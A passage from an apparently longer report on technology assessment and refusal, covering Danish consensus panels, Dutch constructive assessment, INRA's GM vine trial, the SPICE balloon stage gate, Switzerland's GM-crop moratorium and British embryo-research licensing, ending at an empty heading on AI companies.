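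The board continued for more than twenty years after this dispute. By the early 2000s it had about 12 staff and an annual state grant of about 13 million kroner. The government dissolved it in 2011, after more than 20 consensus conferences, according to Participedia, a database of public participation projects. The three parties that had saved the board in 1988 formed a government in October 2011, so the right's old hostility is not an obvious explanation. The panels of 1987 and 1989 do not explain the decision either, since it came more than two decades later.

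On the fourth condition, the Danish case looks much like the American one. Both bodies raised the option of refusal, made enemies, survived while a majority was willing to fund them, and lost their funding years later. Few legislators relied on either body. Heierbacher reports that the Folketing seldom asked the Danish board for a study and that the board had to keep reminding members that it existed. Other countries were copying the board's method, but its reputation abroad did not make up for how little parliament used it.

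Unlike the OTA, the Danish organisation still exists, as the Danish Board of Technology Foundation, though EPTA now lists Denmark as an associate member rather than a full one. A foundation can still convene citizens and let them reject a technology, but it must find a funder for each project. A funder that wants the technology built has little reason to pay for a panel that might oppose it.

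## Constructive technology assessment: changing a design or refusing it

The Danish panels judged technologies from outside, whereas researchers in the Netherlands wanted critics to work with the designers while a design could still change. By the mid-1980s many developers had come to see technology assessment as "technology harassment", in which assessors listed an invention's possible harms and left its makers to defend it. In a memorandum of 1983–84, the Dutch government called for integrating science and technology into society. In 1987 a study for the new Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment, now the Rathenau Institute, set out the constructive approach.

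Johan Schot's *Constructive Technology Assessment*, an encyclopedia article by one of the approach's main theorists, attributes the older system's failures to a division of labour in which laboratories develop technologies without having to think about their effects and regulators later limit their use. Governments passed many environmental rules this way, which put filters on chimneys and catalytic converters in cars, but many of the problems remained.

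Schot's remedy starts from what researchers call scripts, the assumptions that designers build into their products. A designer of ticket machines may assume, for instance, that every passenger has a bank card. If passengers take part early in the design, they can point out the mistake before anyone installs the machines. Schot wants the people involved to anticipate effects regularly, to notice that they are designing social arrangements along with devices, and to learn about their own assumptions as well as the product.

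### Modulating a development

Schot and Rip (1997), in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, describe the aim as the "modulation" of technological developments already under way. On this view, no single body steers a technology. Firms, users, regulators and researchers push it in various directions, and an assessor can at most change how they influence one another. The term "modulation" suits a technology that somebody is already building better than it suits a decision about whether to start.

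Schot and Rip name three strategies. The first is technology forcing, in which an authority demands performance that existing products cannot deliver. In 1990 California's air regulator required that 2 per cent of the cars large manufacturers offered in the state in 1998 have no exhaust emissions, rising to 10 per cent in 2003. Manufacturers protested, and in 1996 the regulator dropped the targets for the years before 2003.

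In strategic niche management, a government or firm shelters a new technology from full competition so that people can learn from using it. Denmark did this with wind power. From 1979 the state paid 30 per cent of the price of approved turbines, then reduced the subsidy in steps before ending it in 1989.

The third strategy is to create loci for alignment, places where developers regularly meet the people their work affects. One example is the Dutch car recycling project, which brought designers together with the firms that dismantled old cars.

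These strategies differ in how much room they leave for refusal. A regulator that forces technology can keep a product off the market if it fails the standard. A government that shelters a technology can withdraw its support, which may be enough to end it. But most constructive assessment has consisted of meetings, which give nobody the power to stop a technology.

### A scenario workshop on nanotechnology

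In the 2000s Arie Rip and his colleagues applied the approach to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at a scale of billionths of a metre. One setting was Frontiers, a network of research institutions developing instruments for the life sciences. Nanotechnology had many promises but few products, so assessors could not simply measure its effects.

An analyst began by visiting laboratories and talking to researchers and firms. Scientists had little reason to put up with an outsider, so the analyst had to earn acceptance by offering useful observations, some of them critical. The analyst then looked for choices that were already becoming hard to reverse because people had invested in them or expected others to follow, and used these to work out where the field would go if its present patterns continued.

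The analyst then wrote several scenarios. In one scenario for a chip that runs medical tests on a drop of blood, a company might launch early and meet public distrust. In another, every company might wait for a rival to move first. The scenarios had to show how firms, regulators and campaigners would react to one another, since each participant usually knew only part of this interaction.

Finally, people from these groups discussed the scenarios at a workshop and considered what they would do in each. In interviews afterwards, participants recognised that they could look beyond their own interests, though some found this easier than others.

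Such a workshop could lead a company to drop a product. Managers might stop funding the chip, for example, if the scenarios persuaded them that hospitals had no use for it. But the workshop took no vote and nobody had to respond to its conclusions, so a company that remained unconvinced could continue as before.

### Whether cooperation can end in refusal

Schot writes that in a society used to constructive assessment, people would treat resistance to a technology as "an opportunity to optimize the design". That is a good response to many objections. If critics show that a city's camera software makes more errors with one group of residents than another, engineers can try to fix it. But some residents may not want the city to identify them at all, and a more accurate system is worse for them.

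The method also depends on developers' goodwill. An assessor known for ending projects would soon lose access to laboratories, so assessors have a reason to present objections as design problems even when nobody tells them to.

Audley Genus, a British scholar of innovation, argued in *Rethinking constructive technology assessment as democratic, reflective, discourse* (2006) that the approach had to become more democratic. Including more people does not make them equal, because developers know the technology best and have usually defined the problem before the others join. A campaigner who opposes a project may get a safer product by taking part, but she may also lend the project support. If she declines, the discussion goes on without her.

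The economist Nathan Rosenberg raised a different objection to the method at a meeting in Tokyo in 2000. He argued that nobody can predict a technology's future effects, which would make trying to anticipate them pointless. Defenders of the method answered that present investments and expectations already limit what can happen later, so assessors have something to study. A forecast can also be useful without coming true, if people act on the warning.

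Schot and Rip had seen the danger Genus points out. Schot agrees that a broader design process is not automatically better, and he expects open controversy to be a normal part of it. Both want assessors to examine their own role and values, but this self-examination does not give a sceptical participant any more power.

A stronger reply is that people's roles can change. Researchers distinguish "enactors", who pursue a project and judge things by whether they help or hinder it, from outsiders, who compare the project with its alternatives. Greenpeace is nearly always an outsider, but its German branch once worked with scientists and a manufacturer to produce a less polluting refrigerator. In principle, a developer could move the other way and start comparing its project with the alternatives. Constructive assessment can therefore end in refusal, but only if the developer agrees or someone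 else has the power to say no.

### The French vines

In December 1999 the weekly Le Canard enchaîné revealed that the champagne maker Moët & Chandon was growing genetically modified vines in an open field. Its parent company, LVMH, immediately destroyed the trial. The firm's researchers then offered the plants to INRA, the French public institute for agricultural research, which had worked with them on the project.

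Only the rootstocks were modified. Growers graft the fruit-bearing part of one vine onto the root of another, so an ordinary vine could grow on a modified root. The modification was meant to protect against fanleaf virus, which is spread by tiny worms in the soil and often kills vines. Growers used to treat the soil with chemicals, but regulators had banned these as too harmful. *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond* (Lemaire, Moneyron and Masson, 2010) reports that results from the Champagne trial, which began in 1996, suggested the modified roots could delay infection by at least three years.

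INRA's managers asked three of the institute's social scientists to organise a consultation. Bertrand, Joly and Marris (2005), in *L'expérience française d'évaluation technologique interactive des recherches sur les vignes transgéniques*, describe how they adapted a Dutch method. They interviewed people about wine, science and genetic modification, then chose a group of fourteen with contrasting outlooks: six from the wine trade, four researchers and four people with no professional involvement. No one represented an organisation, because the organisers expected official representatives to stick to fixed positions. The group met for seven days between April and September 2002.

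Managers could reject the group's conclusions, but they had promised to publish their decision and the reasons for it. They had also set up an independent committee to evaluate the exercise.

INRA asked the group whether to hold a field trial of the modified rootstocks. The group could say no to the trial, but it was not asked whether INRA should be modifying vines at all. Its members widened the discussion to what wine means to people, how growers work, the economics and politics of the trade, and the state of research on vines. They regretted that so little research looked at the whole vine in its surroundings, and they wanted INRA to develop several ways of fighting disease. By discussing what else INRA could study, they came close to asking whether it should do the research at all, but they did not ask it to give up genetic modification.

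The group split over the trial itself. Some members supported it under strict conditions. The others opposed it even if INRA met every condition, because the trial would signal openness to modified vines and could blur the image of wine. Bertrand and colleagues do not report how many members took each side, so it is unclear which was the majority. The split appeared only in the last stage of writing, when there was no time left to discuss it, and several members later said that it exaggerated their differences.

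### What INRA decided, and what became of the trial

On 20 January 2003 INRA announced that it would run the trial for five years if ministers authorised it. It also agreed to test modified vines outdoors only for research on pests and diseases, and not to develop one for growers unless the wine trade clearly asked for it. A new committee of scientists and people from the trade would propose priorities for vine research.

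The limits met many of the concerns of members who wanted conditions. They also amounted to a promise not to deploy, but INRA had made that promise to itself and could withdraw it. No condition could satisfy the members who objected to the signal a trial would send, and INRA overruled them.

Campaign groups including Greenpeace and the farmers' union Confédération paysanne called the exercise a programme for manipulating opinion. In a statement carried by Inf'OGM, a French news service on genetic modification, the union called it a sham debate and an alibi. The union noted that INRA's leaders had already announced their aims in a newspaper in September 2002. That article appeared twelve days after the group delivered its report. It suggests that the managers had made up their minds well before they gave their formal answer, but it does not show that INRA had decided before the group met.

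Joly, Marris and Bertrand (2004), in *Debating on scientific and technical choices*, conceded that the exercise had not increased the public legitimacy of INRA's decision, a result they called "rather reassuring". They thought it had influenced the decision, and the promise about commercial vines and the new committee support that view. Marris, Rip and Joly (2008), in *Interactive Technology Assessment in the Real World*, concluded that such exercises are another arena where a controversy is fought out, not a protected space for ideal debate.

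A local committee started work in Colmar, in Alsace, in spring 2003. Its members included winegrowers, a consumer group, a conservation society, officials and a neighbour of the site, and most opposed genetically modified organisms throughout. Bertrand and colleagues report that the committee proposed more than half the experiments in the final plan. At the first meeting, a winegrower asked whether worms feeding on the roots could pick up a gene and spread it. The scientist in charge replied that the question made no sense, but the chairman overruled him and said the committee would try to answer every question through research.

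The trial's conditions were strict. Alsace growers refused to host it in the official vineyard area, so it took place on INRA's site, with 40 cubic metres of infected soil brought from a vineyard. Workers buried a porous membrane under the plot to contain the worms. They removed the flowers from all 1,588 vines, though only 70 had modified roots, and nobody was to make wine from the plot. The committee also chose a grape variety that Alsace growers do not use.

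Opponents did not think this was enough. An August 2010 document in the archive of the French green party, EELV, questioned how long the membrane would last and argued that sap-sucking insects could carry modified material away even without flowers.

INRA applied for a licence in January 2004, and the government's scientific advisers approved the trial in May. In an online consultation that summer, 67 per cent of replies were against and 10 per cent in favour, according to Noisette (2004), in *France – Nouvelle consultation du public pour les essais*. People chose whether to reply, and the figures also cover a maize trial, so they measure the strength of the opposition better than public opinion. The agriculture ministry then gave no answer for months, probably in part because makers of some of the most famous French wines objected. INRA did not plant the vines until September 2005.

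On 7 September 2009 Pierre Azelvandre, a campaigner with a doctorate in biology, cut down the 70 vines and turned himself in to the police, as Inf'OGM (2009) reported. The roots survived, and INRA grafted new vines onto them after the government renewed its permission. In August 2010, 65 activists uprooted the plants, which ended the field trial. According to Decanter's *French court clears anti-GM vine protesters*, a court in Colmar later quashed 54 convictions, ruling that the field trial had been illegal because the authorities had not properly assessed the risk to the local environment. The ruling could still be appealed further.

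The destruction does not prove that the dialogue failed. Lemaire and colleagues, who worked on the trial and had reason to defend it, say that the committee unanimously wanted to continue after the first attack. INRAE (2021), the institute's successor, also credits the committee with inspiring later joint research with growers and residents. But in seven years the committee improved the trial without ever deciding whether it should take place, which was the question the activists acted on.

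### The stage gate for SPICE

Injecting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might cool the Earth, as large volcanic eruptions do. From 2010, British research councils funded a project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) to study the idea. Teams in Bristol, Cambridge and Oxford worked on which particles to use, how to deliver them and how they would affect the climate.

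The Cambridge engineers planned one outdoor test. A balloon would hold up a hose one kilometre long, and they would pump 150 litres of water through it. They wanted to know how wind moved the balloon and hose so they could model a system twenty times as high. The test posed almost no danger, but it would have been Britain's first field trial of climate engineering.

The main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), therefore set a stage gate. The team could not spend money on the test until the council approved it. The council took advice from a panel of five: an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, a member from civil society and two social scientists. The panel's chairman, Phil Macnaghten, lists the criteria and results in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* (2023).

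| What the team had to show | Panel's finding |
|---|---|
| The test is safe, and its main risks are known, managed and acceptable | Passed |
| It complies with regulations | Passed |
| The team can explain the project's nature and purpose clearly to outsiders | Passed, pending further work |
| The team has described possible future uses and their effects, and will review them as knowledge grows | Passed, pending further work |
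| The team has identified ways of finding out what the public and affected groups think of those uses | Passed, pending further work |

An ordinary safety review would have let the balloon fly, since the test met the first two criteria. The other three required the team to consider the technology the test was meant to support. But none of them required the team to consider whether anyone should develop that technology, although Cambridge's announcement, *SPICE Project announced at British Science Festival*, said that the panel would inform discussion of "how and if" to develop it. The fifth criterion required the team only to identify ways of learning what the public thought, so a team could have met it even if the public turned out to be strongly opposed.

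*Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) found that almost all participants in its discussions were willing to let the test go ahead as research but were uncomfortable with using particles to cool the climate. Macnaghten later held seven discussion groups and found that people doubted the test could be kept separate from the technology. They thought that the full effects would appear only once somebody used the technology, and that a single control over the planet's temperature would leave no room for democratic dissent.

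### Why the balloon never flew

The team announced the test in September 2011, before it had met all the criteria. About 60 organisations signed a petition against it, according to Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring*. ETC Group, the Canadian organisation behind the petition, called the project "the Trojan Hose" and said the test would send the wrong signal to other countries. Those countries had adopted a moratorium on geoengineering under the UN biodiversity convention in October 2010, but it was not legally binding and made an exception for small-scale research, so it was arguable whether the moratorium covered the test. The EPSRC postponed the test so that the team could do more work on the criteria it had not yet met.

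Macnaghten and Richard Owen, a specialist in responsible innovation, reviewed the process in Nature that November. In a passage quoted in The Reluctant Geoengineer (2011), the blog of SPICE's leader, Matthew Watson, they wrote that the council should have designed the gate before the project began, and that nobody should have announced a date for the test until the team had passed it. Announcing the date made the test look settled when it still depended on passing the gate.

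On 16 May 2012 the partners jointly called off the test. Watson gave three reasons in The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed news* (2012). First, there were no international rules for such research, and Watson personally felt that even a harmless demonstration was "somewhat premature". Second, an earlier patent application covered the delivery system, and much of the team had learned of it only a year into the project. Third, discussing these problems would take so long that the results would come too late to be of much use to SPICE, so postponing the test amounted to cancelling it.

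Hugh Hunt, the Cambridge engineer in charge of the balloon work, was blunter in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*. He said the council had told the team not to spend money on the test without its approval, the approval had not come, and "we've decided we've had enough of waiting". Peter Cox, a climate scientist at Exeter, also said the team had never passed the gate.

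Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* reports that Hunt was one of three people behind the patent application. He therefore had a reason to stress the delay. He saw patents as normal in engineering and said any income would go to charity. According to Scientific American's *Canceled* (2012), nobody suggested misconduct, but Watson and others feared the application would look like a conflict of interest.

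The two accounts are compatible. The gate never led to a refusal, but it stopped the team from flying the balloon in autumn 2011, and during the delay the patent and the team's own doubts became harder to ignore. Without the gate, the test would probably have taken place before most of this became known.

The cancellation was also narrow. Computer modelling, laboratory work and research on particles continued, and the Cambridge team turned to testing kites without water. John Shepherd, who had chaired a Royal Society report on geoengineering, called the balloon an "optional extra". The council lost little by giving it up, so the decision tested the gate much less than stopping all of SPICE would have.

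### Dialogue with and without a decision point

Discussion mattered in SPICE because the EPSRC could not release the money until the team had dealt with the points raised. The French group had more time and asked broader questions, but its "no" could not hold up the project in the same way. INRA had to read and answer the objection, and could then go ahead. The right to a written answer still gives a sceptic more than a nanotechnology workshop does, because managers have to give reasons that others can attack. But the sceptic still has to persuade the people who want the project.

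The French trial did have a decision point, the government's licence. European law requires permission to release a modified organism, so INRA could not proceed in 2004 when the ministry gave no answer, just as the balloon could not proceed without the EPSRC's approval. But the licence was separate from the dialogue. The group's doubts about the image of wine had no formal place in the scientific advisers' review of risk, and the ministry did not explain its delay. If the ministry had been required to answer the group's report before issuing a licence, someone other than INRA would at least have considered the case made by the members who opposed the trial.

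Delay at a decision point can also end a sound project if its budget and end date are fixed, and the funder never has to say why. Hunt's complaint about waiting was therefore fair. The EPSRC could have set a deadline for its decision, kept the test on hold unless it approved, and published its reasons. Researchers would then have known what to change, or learned that no change would be enough.

The gate applied only to one project and one source of funding. Hunt said he still hoped to fly a test balloon one day, outside SPICE, and a privately funded team would not have needed the EPSRC's approval.

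## Laws that start from prohibition: Swiss modified crops and British embryo research

The EPSRC's stage gate applied to one balloon and the French licence to one plot of vines, but default prohibition applies the same rule to a whole class of activities. Since 2005 Swiss law has barred officials from licensing genetically modified crops for commercial growing. The ban runs for a fixed period and would lapse if parliament did not keep extending it. A British Act of 1990 made it a crime to create or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence, and that prohibition has no end date, so it stays in force unless parliament changes it.

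### The Swiss vote of 2005

On 27 November 2005, 55.7 per cent of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, according to Coleman Brantschen's study of the interests behind the vote. The proposal was a popular initiative, which citizens can put to a national vote by collecting enough signatures, and it became part of the constitution. Parliament had earlier discussed a ten-year halt, but a majority did not support it, according to Hofmann's (2012) article in the newspaper NZZ, *Wenig Risiken und Nutzen mit Gen-Pflanzen*.

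Before the moratorium, anyone who wanted to market a genetically modified organism already needed a federal licence, according to *Legal bases and requirements*, a page from the Swiss environment office (BAFU). During the moratorium, officials could not grant that licence for plants, seed or animals meant for farming, gardening or forestry. If the moratorium ended, a seed company would still need a licence for each crop.

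The science committee of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, lists the exemptions from the halt in *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024). Researchers could still work with modified plants in laboratories and greenhouses and run field trials. Companies could import approved modified food and animal feed. In this report's terms, voters had chosen non-deployment in Swiss fields, but they had not stopped anyone from developing or eating modified crops.

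### What researchers found during the halt

In December 2005 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, commissioned a national research programme, NFP 59, on the benefits and risks of releasing modified plants. Its budget was 12 million francs, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants*. The moratorium exempted field trials, so researchers could collect evidence on the plants that farmers were not allowed to grow. This lessens Collingridge's problem of having to decide in ignorance.

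The programme's final report, *Nutzen und Risiken der Freisetzung gentechnisch veränderter Pflanzen* (NFP 59, 2012), draws on 30 projects and three reviews of research from abroad. A research consortium grew modified wheat in Zurich and in Pully, on Lake Geneva, and studied its effects on root fungi, insects, soil microbes, wild grasses and neighbouring plants. Vandals damaged the Zurich site in June 2008, and the programme received another 3 million francs to protect the fields. Security eventually cost 78 centimes for every franc spent on the trials' research.

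None of the projects found an environmental risk that came from genetic modification itself, and a review of more than 1,000 foreign studies supported this finding. Researchers abroad had seen four kinds of harm in fields of modified crops, including pests that became resistant and weeds that spread after farmers used too much herbicide. But poor farming causes the same harms with conventionally bred crops. The programme ran no long-term health studies and relied on research from countries that had grown modified crops for more than 15 years, which showed no harm to human or animal health.

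The benefits looked small too. Farmers growing the modified crops then on sale would save on pest control and other costs, but spend roughly as much on more expensive seed and on keeping the harvest separate from ordinary crops. Only 20 to 30 per cent of consumers said they would buy modified food, though 70 to 80 per cent wanted to be able to choose.

The steering committee then recommended that regulators judge a new plant by its properties, whatever method breeders had used, and that they ease the rules for field trials. It also advised parliament to base the law on what future plants might do for sustainable farming, not on the modest value of existing ones. According to Hofmann, the working group that had led the campaign for the moratorium called the summary tendentious and said it dressed up disappointing economic results with speculation. The charge of speculation is fair, since the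 advice about future plants rests on a forecast, but it does not apply to the environmental findings, on which the Swiss trials and the foreign studies agreed.

### Five extensions

Parliament has extended the moratorium five times, and the main reason has changed along the way.

| Decided | New end date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | November 2013 | Let the research programme finish |
| 2013 | End of 2017 | Write rules for growing modified and ordinary crops side by side |
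| 2017 | End of 2021 | Protect production without modified organisms, and consumers' choice |
| 2022 | End of 2025 | Draft an approval system for plants from new breeding techniques |
| 2025 | End of 2030 | Finish that system, which was late |

The first extension fits the definition of a moratorium well, because the halt was to last until evidence was available. The government asked for it so that the researchers could finish "without political pressure", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Extension of moratorium “For GMO-free agriculture”*.

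When the evidence came in 2012, the government supported a further halt because Switzerland still had no rules on matters such as the distance between modified and ordinary fields. It later proposed grouping modified crops in designated areas. Parliament rejected the proposed rules in 2017 and extended the halt, so members who cited the lack of rules as a reason for waiting had helped to prolong it.

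By the time of the fourth extension, breeders were using newer techniques, such as CRISPR, that can alter a plant's own genes precisely without adding any from another species. Some of the resulting plants are almost impossible to tell from conventionally bred ones. In 2023, after two independent legal opinions, the government concluded that plants made with these techniques still counted as genetically modified under Swiss law, so the moratorium covered them too. Parliament had asked for a draft law on these plants by mid-2024, but the government missed the deadline, partly because it wanted to see what the European Union would propose.

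The National Council's science committee then proposed extending the moratorium to the end of 2027. It skipped the usual public consultation on the grounds that everyone's position was already known. The government preferred a five-year extension, and parliament agreed. Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025) reports that the National Council voted 153 to 42 to extend it to 2030. According to Swissinfo, nobody in the Senate voted against the extension.

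The halt was set to end unless parliament acted. It continued because the government was late in drafting new rules and the Senate's committee feared that expiry would leave a "legal vacuum", as Swissinfo reported in 2024. The end date therefore helped supporters of modified crops much less than it seemed to.

The planned law would create a narrow exception to the moratorium. According to an explanation by the Swiss government, it would cover plants that contain no genes from other species and that bring added value for farming, the environment or consumers. An applicant would have to show that a plant was useful as well as safe, much as the minority on the Bundestag's nuclear commission had wanted for Kalkar. *Neues Gentechnik-Spezialgesetz hebelt Vorsorgeprinzip aus und führt Konsument:innen in die Irre* (2025), from the Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei, which opposes genetically modified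 crops, says that the draft undermines precaution and restricts consumers' choice. *Nach Verabschiedung der EU-Regeln für neue Züchtungsverfahren* (2026), from the industry association scienceindustries, says that the draft's conditions would make the techniques much harder to use.

In June 2026 the European Parliament approved looser rules for some modified plants (Schuller 2026, *Gentech*). The EU will treat plants with a few changes that could have arisen in ordinary breeding like conventional ones, and will require labels only on their seed. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and approval. Switzerland bans imports of undeclared modified products, so Swiss opponents of modified crops now want the government to develop tests and check imports. Testing will be difficult for plants that laboratories can't distinguish from ordinary ones. A country can decide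 alone what its farmers grow, but keeping modified products out becomes harder when its main trading partner stops tracking them.

### A legitimate choice or a permanent halt in disguise

The research programme mainly addressed risk, but many supporters of the moratorium had other reasons. The Swiss farmers' union told Hofmann's newspaper in 2012 that modified crops did not pay, so it saw no reason to give up the marketing advantage of a country without them. Under the quality strategy of the Swiss farming and food sector, which the agriculture minister supported, farmers were to forgo modified organisms to take advantage of market opportunities. In 2005, Coleman Brantschen found that farmers had little to gain from the crops in the short run and that their organisations could profit from a "GM-free" label. A study showing that modified wheat does not harm soil fungi does not change these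 economic reasons.

On this reading, the moratorium is a legitimate choice about what kind of farming the country wants. Public support has lasted. In a survey paid for by Syngenta and Bayer, two companies that sell modified seed, 79 per cent of people backed an extension, according to VLOG's *Switzerland extends moratorium also for new genetic engineering*. The companies had nothing to gain from this result, which makes it easier to believe. Each extension is an ordinary law, so opponents could have forced a national vote by collecting 50,000 citizens' signatures within 100 days, but nobody did. The science committee added that the moratorium had had no recognisable effect on the Swiss economy.

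Hofmann gave the other interpretation in a commentary beside the news report. Voters had approved a five-year halt, parliament had extended it to eight years, and an extension to twelve was planned. The halt will now last at least 25 years. Lawyers in the research programme concluded that a short extension to write new rules was constitutional, but that a long-term moratorium would require a constitutional amendment, and therefore a national vote, because the constitution provides for different kinds of farming to exist side by side. Parliament has reached a long-term halt without that vote by adding three to five years at a time.

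The halt may also have done harm that the committee's finding does not cover. Nobody can count the crops that breeders would have developed for Swiss fields if they had expected to sell them. The programme warned that expertise would move abroad, and that without it Switzerland could not monitor imported products properly. But Syngenta moved its plant biotechnology research to the United States in 2004, before the vote, so the moratorium cannot explain every departure. The United States and Canada complained at the World Trade Organization that the fourth extension was protectionist. That complaint is hard to dismiss because farmers defend the halt as a marketing advantage.

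The first reading is stronger on whether Switzerland was entitled to refuse. The refusal had democratic support, and people may reject a technology because they see no use for it. But the second is right that "moratorium" became the wrong word, because the law set an end date and never specified what finding would end the halt. If the 2005 text had stated that the halt would end once research found no special risk and rules for separate cultivation were in force, parliament would have had to admit in 2012 that it had other reasons for continuing it. It could then have asked voters to approve a permanent rule based on those reasons.

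American biologists ended their own moratorium much sooner. In July 1974, Paul Berg and colleagues called for a halt to recombinant DNA experiments such as those that might give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or genes from cancer-causing viruses. At Asilomar the following February, scientists drew up rules to replace the general halt. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. The halt could end quickly because the people who had called for it also wrote the conditions for resuming work, and most of them wanted to resume. According to Issues in Science and Technology, almost everyone at the meeting was a life sciences researcher. They asked how to do the experiments safely, but had no mandate to ask whether the public wanted them done and no power to punish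 a laboratory that ignored the rules.

### How Britain came to license embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. Doctors could now create human embryos in a laboratory, and no law governed what they did with them. In 1984 a government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a new authority to license both treatment and research, and a 14-day limit on keeping an embryo. Three of its sixteen members opposed all research on embryos.

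Many members of parliament agreed with those three. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to give preliminary approval to Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the time for debate.

When the government introduced its own bill in 1989, it drafted two versions of the clause on embryo research, one banning it and the other allowing it under licence. Members who wanted a ban did not have to work out how it would operate, because the text was already written. This is about as far as a government can go to make refusal a real option. In April 1990, days after doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested for inherited disease, the Commons chose licensed research by 364 votes to 193. Supporters of research had needed five years and evidence of a medical benefit to overcome the 1985 majority against it.

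The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids some activities outright, such as keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days or placing a human embryo in an animal. Other activities, including creating an embryo outside the body and doing research on one, are crimes without a licence. Working without a licence can lead to two years in prison, and doing something forbidden outright can lead to ten.

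The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which began work in 1991, grants the licences. It cannot license anything on the forbidden list, however good the case, because only Parliament can change that list. Researchers must show that their project serves a purpose named in the law and requires embryos. Proposals to license advanced AI would likewise put the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to go ahead.

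Parliament also limited the influence of the people the authority regulates. The HFEA's chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher. Doctors, researchers and those who fund them must make up fewer than half of the other members, whereas they made up almost all of the Asilomar meeting.

### Mitochondrial donation and the people who could have stopped it

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. They carry 37 genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers, and faults in these genes can cause severe disease of the brain, heart and muscles. In mitochondrial donation, doctors take the nuclear DNA, which holds nearly all of a person's genes, from the mother's egg either before or just after fertilisation. They put it into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria, after removing the donor's nuclear DNA. The child has genes from three people, and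 a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children.

Scientists at Newcastle University wanted to develop the method. Several bodies had the power to stop them between their first experiments on human embryos and the treatment of patients.

| Step | Who could have stopped it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research, 2005 | The HFEA | Refused a licence at first, then granted it on appeal |
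| Revision of the Act, 2008 | Parliament | Kept treatment illegal but allowed a later exception |
| Draft exception, 2013–14 | Health ministers | Decided to go ahead after reviews and consultations |
| Vote on the exception, 2015 | Either House of Parliament | Both approved it |
| Licence for a clinic, 2017 | The HFEA | Licensed the Newcastle clinic |
| Each treatment, from 2018 | The HFEA, case by case | Had approved 35 patients by July 2025 |

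In its 2008 revision of the embryo research law, Parliament barred clinics from placing in a woman any egg or embryo with altered nuclear or mitochondrial DNA. Ministers could, without a new Act, propose an exception for methods that prevent serious mitochondrial disease, but both Houses would have to approve that use in a recorded vote.

Before that vote, an expert panel assembled by the HFEA reviewed the science in 2011, 2013 and 2014. Each time it found no evidence that the methods were unsafe and asked for more experiments. In 2011 it said it was critical to test one of the methods in monkeys. In 2013 it withdrew that demand because monkey eggs seemed to respond differently from human ones. Withdrawing it may well have been right scientifically, but critics could fairly complain that the panel had dropped its own condition when researchers could not meet it. The panel had no veto and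 could only give ministers a reason to wait.

The HFEA also held a public consultation in 2012, with workshops, open meetings, an opinion survey and a questionnaire, and told the government that it had found general support. In the same year the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, judged the treatment ethical if researchers could show that it was safe and effective enough. The health department consulted again in 2014 on its draft text, and most of the roughly 1,850 replies opposed the change. As with the French vines, people chose whether to reply, so the count is a poor measure of opinion. In any case, ministers had already decided to proceed and were asking about the details of the rules, not the principle that some respondents objected to.

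On 3 February 2015, after a debate of about 90 minutes, the House of Commons approved the exception by 382 to 128, with members free to vote as they wished. Opponents argued that the safety tests were incomplete and that nobody should make changes that later generations would inherit. Members could not amend the text, only accept or reject it. Three weeks later, in the House of Lords, Lord Deben proposed that a joint committee first examine the treatment's safety and legality, which would have been a kind of moratorium. Peers defeated his proposal by 280 to 48 and then approved the exception.

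Clinics still could not treat anyone. Laboratory results in 2016 suggested that the few faulty mitochondria carried over with the mother's DNA could occasionally multiply again, so the method would reduce the risk of disease without removing it. The expert panel therefore advised the HFEA to allow treatment only for women who had little chance of a healthy child by other methods, such as testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one. The HFEA accepted this advice in December 2016 and licensed the Newcastle clinic in March 2017. An HFEA committee has to approve each patient separately.

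In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that eight babies had been born to seven women. The share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in the babies ranged from undetectable to 16 per cent, well below the level at which disease usually appears. The results are encouraging, but eight young children cannot show how people conceived this way will fare as adults or whether their own children will be healthy.

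### What the British system costs, and why it lasted

Twelve years passed between the first research licence and the clinic's licence. By then, some women who could have had a healthy child were too old to try. The delay had some value, because a clinic that treated them too early might have harmed their children, but the prohibition put the burden of waiting on people who could not easily make up the lost time. It also applied only in Britain. In 2016 doctors from New York, who could not legally do the transfer in the United States, announced the birth of a boy after completing the treatment in Mexico.

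The health ministers' role shared a weakness with the French trial. Because prohibition was the default, they could have refused by not drafting the exception. There would then have been no vote, and they would not have had to explain themselves.

Opponents of mitochondrial donation complained, conversely, that the prohibition was too easy to loosen. Parliament had already widened the permitted research purposes in 2001 to include work on serious diseases, and each exception can become a precedent for the next. The record gives this argument limited support. Clinics still may not start a pregnancy with an embryo with altered nuclear DNA, and the 14-day limit has held since 1990, although the HFEA proposed in 2024 to extend it to 28 days. So far, each important exception has needed its own vote, which gives opponents a public chance to fight it.

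In 2010 a new British government planned to abolish the HFEA and give its work to other regulators, as part of a drive to cut the number of public bodies. It dropped the plan in 2013 after a consultation in which most replies opposed it. Congress had closed the OTA for a similar reason, which ended the office's studies but left every technology free to go ahead as before. If Britain had abolished the HFEA, unlicensed work on embryos would still have been a crime, and another body would have had to license the clinics. Clinics also pay most of the HFEA's budget through fees, so it does not depend on a yearly vote, but it has some financial interest in a busy industry.

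## Decisions not to build or release inside AI companies

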